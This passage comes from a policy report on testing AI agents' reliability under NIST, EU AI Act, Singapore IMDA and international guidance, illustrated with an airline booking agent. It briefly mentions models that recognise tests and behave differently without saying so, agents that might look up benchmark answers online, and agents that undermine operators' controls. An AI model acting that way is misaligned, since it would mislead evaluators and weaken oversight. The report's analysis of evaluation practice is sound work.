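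The draft also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt's format or the conditions in the task environment, although both can change the results. NIST suggests reporting results for each item as well as totals, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Transcripts would let outsiders check which conditions an agent encountered.

### Princeton's request to NIST

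Researchers at Princeton University ask NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective alongside capability. NIST's draft focuses on capability, although NIST notes that many of the draft's practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The researchers point out that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI.

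The researchers want evaluators to run each task several times as a basic requirement and to choose benchmarks that let them reword tasks, change data formats and inject faults. They also want evaluators to ask agents how confident they are and to report the worst outcomes as well as the average. Claims about an agent should state whether a person will check its work.

The comment draws on tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. When the team removed the τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for almost all agents. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the key marks that answer wrong. Evaluators who measure reliability therefore need cleaner answer keys than evaluators who only rank models by accuracy.

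The case for making reliability an objective is strong, because an evaluator who has not chosen it as a goal has little reason to pay for repeated runs. But the researchers are promoting their own framework, and running everything five times costs about five times as much. They also claim that the necessary tools already exist, which is true for repeated runs, but a tester who injects faults still has no operational profile to base the fault rates on. Adopting the proposal would expose inconsistent agents but would not ensure that the test conditions resemble the airline's.

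### Evaluation probes and monitoring

*Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, which NIST published in May 2026, describes a research project on automated checks that run during an agent's work or afterwards. So far the checks cover only factual grounding, meaning whether the agent's sources support its claims.

The researchers built an agent that answers a research question from a set of documents. It assesses every passage for relevance and writes a report with citations. A language model then applies three probes to each citation. The first checks whether the source supports the claim, the second whether the agent left out part of the source's message, and the third whether the source is strong enough for the claim. The software stores each probe's verdict and reasons in an audit trail.

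The slides in NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* list the fixed set of documents as an advantage because the agent doesn't have to search for information during the experiment. This makes the probes easier to study but removes much of the variation that makes agents hard to test. The project therefore can't yet show how reliably an agent finds the evidence it needs.

For the airline, a probe could check whether the fare rules support the fee the agent quoted. It would be less useful when the booking tool falsely reports success, because an agent that repeats the report is faithful to its source and its claim would pass. To catch the error, the probe would have to read the reservation itself. Such a probe would be worth adding, and NIST designed the system so that others can add probes.

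Another NIST document, AI 800-4, covers monitoring AI systems after deployment (see section 2.4). Common practices for recording what agents do are still being planned. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST intends to examine how logging should change for AI incidents and may develop shared concepts for tracing a system's behaviour. It is also considering guidance on malfunctions that cause harm, which could cover an agent wrongly cancelling a booking.

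### Where the documents stood in December 2026

NIST said on its website in July 2026 that it was updating the framework and would update the Playbook afterward. It appears not to have published a revised framework by early December. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. These changes would affect the subcategories on workforce diversity, for example, but give no reason to expect new wording in 2.3 or 2.5.

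AI 800-2 also appears to still be a draft. Its comment period closed on March 31, 2026, and the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to the draft in July.

NIST appears to have no profile that adapts the framework to agents. In April 2026, it listed its work on agents as a standards initiative, projects on agents' identity and permissions, and additions to its cybersecurity guidance. The framework profile it announced at the time concerns critical infrastructure.

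NIST's later publications on agents have mostly dealt with security and loss of control. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for cases in which agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. These practices would not cover an agent that books the wrong flight while following its instructions. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and other AI systems, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment.

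"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI in most official documents. The centre behind AI 800-2 also has a new name, and the two November drafts are numbered in a new series, SP 2400. The final version of AI 800-2 may therefore have a different number.

AI 200-2 is the recent draft most relevant to the airline. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. Comments closed on October 6. The method could help the airline design a test for its booking system, but two airlines that follow it could still produce reliability figures that can't be compared.

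## What European, Singaporean and international guidance says about test conditions

An airline can find more official advice on testing its agent outside the United States, nearly all of it voluntary. The exception is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which legally requires testing for some systems.

### Binding duties under the EU AI Act

The Act's testing requirements apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that changes flights would probably not be in that class, but one that ranks applicants for cabin-crew jobs would be, because the Act lists employment as a high-risk field, along with education, migration and access to essential services.

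In the text adopted in 2024, Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to test the system before release. The provider must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for that purpose. Providers may test under real-world conditions but don't have to.

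Article 15 requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

Neither article mentions tools that a system chooses while it runs, but the duty of resilience is broad enough to cover them. If the recruitment agent rejects a candidate because its document reader returned an empty page for the CV, the provider can't blame someone else.

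The word "consistently" is harder to apply. Suppose the provider sets a threshold of 95% agreement with experienced recruiters, tests the agent once on each of several hundred applications and gets 96%. That score could come from an agent that judges nine applicants in ten correctly every time and the tenth correctly in only 60% of runs. The provider could detect this only by running the agent repeatedly on the same application, and Article 9 does not specify whether providers must do so.

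The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the requirements will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the recruitment agent, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

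### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is for companies that make models, not airlines that use them. AKD's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary code that providers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely across the EU market.

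Signatories must consider four specified risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. A wrongly changed booking is not among them, but the chapter lists unreliable performance and access to tools as possible sources of such risks, so the reliability of agents is partly within its scope.

Appendix 3 requires signatories to evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

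- *Internal validity* means that the results are as accurate as possible for the test setting. Evaluators can show it with large enough samples, close inspection of trajectories, and repeated runs under different conditions.
- *External validity* means that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Evaluators can show it by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use and how diverse it is.
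- *Reproducibility* means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Evaluators can show it by having an independent party repeat the test, for example.

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed these three criteria for evaluations in the EU, together with a fourth, portability, which is not in the appendix.

The appendix comes closest to addressing tool choice where it covers *elicitation*, the work of bringing out what a model can do. Signatories must do this under conditions that match how they expect people to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or access to tools. They must consider their own planned products and any they know of that are already built on similar models. The chapter also treats copies of a model with access to different tools as different versions.

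This is more specific than NIST's "similar" conditions, but the model's maker is still unlikely to know about the airline's six tools or the exact wording of their replies. The maker can test with a typical customer-service scaffold, but a model's score can change greatly with the scaffold, so the airline can't rely on the maker's result even if the maker followed the appendix carefully.

Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. After a serious incident, they must also report the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the inputs that contributed to it. For an agent, those inputs include every tool reply it read before the incident. A signatory might not have these replies, because the deploying company's scaffold sends the calls and receives the replies.

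### When realism and reproducibility conflict

A test of a booking agent has more external validity if the agent works with live systems, where seats sell out and services fail. But the test is more reproducible if the database starts in the same state every time and nobody else uses it. ToolBench, for example, relied on live services, which made its early results hard to repeat.

The conflict is smaller if "consistent results" means consistent success rates instead of identical runs. Suppose two laboratories each run the same test 300 times on an agent with a true success rate of 90%. Even if they do everything identically, the difference between their measured success rates has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1/300), or 2.4 percentage points. A difference of up to about 5 points therefore doesn't indicate that the test failed to reproduce.

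On a live system, the true success rate can change too. If the second laboratory tests during a busy weekend, when the agent succeeds only 85% of the time, the results will tend to differ by 5 points however many runs each laboratory adds. Both results may be valid for the week when each laboratory tested.

A simulator can combine some of the benefits by running disturbances on a fixed schedule. For example, it could take the booking system down from the fourth minute of a run to the ninth and sell the last evening seat in the sixth. Another laboratory could repeat this exactly, and a hundred schedules based on the airline's logs would provide the diversity that the appendix counts as evidence of external validity. But the agent would still influence what it encountered, since one that books in the third minute would never encounter the outage. Testers therefore need to publish both the schedule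 and the share of runs in which the agent encountered each disturbance.

Such a schedule can include only disturbances that somebody has recorded or imagined. To find others, the airline needs some live testing, which it can document but not repeat. Appendix 3 has no rule for which criterion should take priority when they conflict. By accepting documentation as evidence of external validity, it allows evaluators to use a simplified environment as long as they describe the differences. That is practical, but listing the differences doesn't show how much they change the result. Zhou and colleagues had to replace τ-bench's simulated customers with people to measure that effect.

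### Singapore's framework for agents

Of the official guidance covered here, Singapore's is the most detailed on testing agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA)'s *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) presents the framework as guidance in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), so it creates no new legal duty to test.

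In version 1.0 of its guidance, from January 2026, Singapore's IMDA suggests testing whether an agent completes its task, follows its policies, and copes with errors and unusual cases. It also suggests testing whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order, with the right permissions and inputs. IMDA suggests that testers examine the whole workflow as well as the final output, and that they test agents that work together both separately and as a group.

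Checking the order of tool calls can produce false failures when several orders work equally well. Testers who follow this advice should specify only the order that matters, as ToolSandbox does with its milestones. The airline's agent must tell the customer about a fee before charging the card, but it can look up flights at any point.

IMDA recommends testing agents in an environment that mirrors production "as closely as possible", with tools and outside services that behave as they would in use. It says organisations should weigh this realism against the risk of giving an untested agent access to tools that affect the real world. IMDA also calls agents' behaviour inherently random and dependent on context, so it recommends test sets that cover the different conditions an agent may encounter, run several times with small changes where necessary.

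IMDA's advice combines all three approaches to testing but doesn't specify a number of runs, a fault rate or an acceptable failure rate. The SSCBench results show that designing a test set to include a condition doesn't guarantee that a run will meet it, so an organisation that follows the advice should check which conditions its runs met.

IMDA recommends releasing an agent gradually after testing, for instance to trained or experienced users first. This limits the damage from early mistakes but makes the early results less representative. For example, airline employees who know the fare rules will write clearer requests than stranded passengers, so the agent's success rate may drop when passengers start using it. To predict the agent's eventual failure rate, the airline needs a random sample of ordinary customers at some stage, even if it begins with employees.

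IMDA recommends logging each step of an agent's workflow so that people can find where something went wrong. Because the logs can be enormous, it suggests prioritizing high-risk actions such as database updates and payments. This is sensible for stopping dangerous actions, but it could hide the cause of a reliability problem. If a booking tool falsely reports success, for example, investigators need to know whether the agent read the reservation again. Reading is a low-risk action, so a company that saves only the updates would see a normal request to change a flight and a normal reply.

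IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It adds advice on managing changes, because a small change can have an outsized effect, particularly in a complex system. Removing the interface cue in SSCBench had such an effect. The new version also adds logging and monitoring to its list of an agent's core components.

### International advice and unofficial proposals

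The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore. Its best-practice document of July 2026 gives independent evaluators non-binding advice on automated tests of language models. Evaluations of agents are outside the document's scope, although many of its practices also apply to them.

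The Network says that agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the isolated environment in which the agent works. It refers evaluators to four other documents on these questions, including NIST's AI 800-2, an example protocol from METR and the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues. For open-world evaluations, it refers them to Kapoor and colleagues. The methods in these references are useful, but most appear in research papers and a NIST draft, so there is still no agreed international procedure for testing an agent.

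For external validity, the Network recommends that a test reflect the conditions of use as closely as is practical. If the model will serve customers, for example, the prompt format, interaction style and task difficulty should resemble those of real conversations. The same reasoning applies to the wording of tool outputs and how often tools fail, although the example does not cover tools.

The Network also discusses how much evaluators should adjust a model's prompts and settings before testing it. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator may search for the instructions that produce the highest score. To measure reliability or typical performance, the evaluator needs a result that reflects how the model would perform in practice. For the airline, this means testing with the instructions it will deploy, even if better ones exist. If the airline does improve its instructions, the Network's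 general advice is to use separate tasks for the adjustments and the final score, so that instructions tailored to the test don't inflate the score.

A model may also behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, which threatens external validity. The Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a transcript with no mention of testing is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. It recommends reporting any such mentions and discussing how they might affect the result.

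Some of the Network's advice against cheating can reduce the external validity of agent tests. The Network suggests disabling internet access where the test doesn't need it, which is easy for a set of mathematics questions. An agent that has to compare hotel prices on the web needs that access, which might also let it look up the benchmark's answers. A tester could allow only the websites that the task requires, but would then not see how the agent chooses among sites on the open web.

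Two proposals address agents more directly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released a draft agentic profile in March 2026, and researchers at UC Berkeley have written a risk-management profile for agents. Neither has official force, but a company could require a supplier to follow one by writing it into a contract.

### The requirements side by side

The table compares the four official documents. Only the AI Act is law, so for the other three, "who tests" means the organisation that has signed up to the document or is meant to follow its advice.

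| Document | Who tests | Test conditions | How often | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider of the system | Suited to the system's purpose, with real-world tests optional | Before release, and during development as appropriate | Accuracy levels and metrics, in the instructions for use |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk and, in most cases, independent evaluators | Scaffold and tools equivalent to those in expected use | No set number of runs, but enough time and computing power for repeats | Evaluations, their results and how the model fits into larger systems |
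| IMDA | The organisation that deploys the agent | As close to production as safety allows | Several runs before release, then continued testing | Each step of the workflow, with priority for high-risk actions |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Independent evaluators of models | As close to actual use as is practical | Several trials per test item | Full logs, the model version and provider, and all relevant settings |

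None of the four sets a minimum number of runs or requires testers to report which conditions the agent encountered. The Network's full logs would contain that information because they include the model's interactions with its environment, but someone would still have to extract it.

### Prescribed conditions or the deployer's choice

All four documents leave the exact test conditions to the organisation doing the testing. The main argument for prescribing them is that this organisation often has an interest in a good result. Suppose an agent fails in 2% of runs when every tool works and in 20% of runs in which a tool fails. If a share q of the runs includes a tool failure, the overall failure rate is

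0.02 · (1 − q) + 0.20 · q

An airline that lets tools fail in 1% of its test runs would report a failure rate of 2.2%. If it let them fail in 20% of runs, it would report 5.6%. If the highest failure rate allowed were 3%, the airline could decide whether the agent passes by choosing how often tools fail in the tests, and a customer who saw only the final percentage would not notice. Prescribed test conditions would prevent this and let buyers compare agents from different suppliers.

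But a single prescribed value would be wrong for most companies. If a regulator fixed q at 10%, the agent would fail 3.8% of its test runs, too many to meet the limit. An airline whose tools fail in only 1% of runs would then have to reject an agent that would meet the limit in use. An airline with a very unreliable booking system might approve an agent that would fail too often in use. A regulator would also find q difficult to prescribe because it depends on how many calls the agent makes.

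Prescribed tests have other disadvantages. Developers can prepare their agents for a published test, and a mistake in it lasts until somebody changes the rule. Rabanser and colleagues could leave out the τ-bench tasks with known errors, but a company that had to use an official version would have had to wait for a correction.

A better rule would specify what testers must report and let them choose the conditions. In the example, the airline would publish the agent's failure rates with and without a tool failure, the number of runs behind each rate, and the share of runs that included a tool failure. Another company could then put its own q into the formula and get 2.2%, 3.8% or 5.6%. The answer would be approximate, because tools can fail in different ways and an agent that makes more calls may differ in other respects too. It would still be more useful than a single percentage measured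 under conditions the reader doesn't know.

A company can follow reporting rules and still leave out a test condition that would embarrass it. Where a failure could do serious harm, there is a good case for having the results checked independently and for requiring every tester to include a few conditions, such as a timeout, a false report of success and an interruption halfway through a change. Appendix 3 already requires independent evaluators in most cases, but only for models with systemic risk. For an agent that moves passengers to a later flight, the cost of an outside evaluator may be hard to justify, and the airline's customers will soon report some of the failures.
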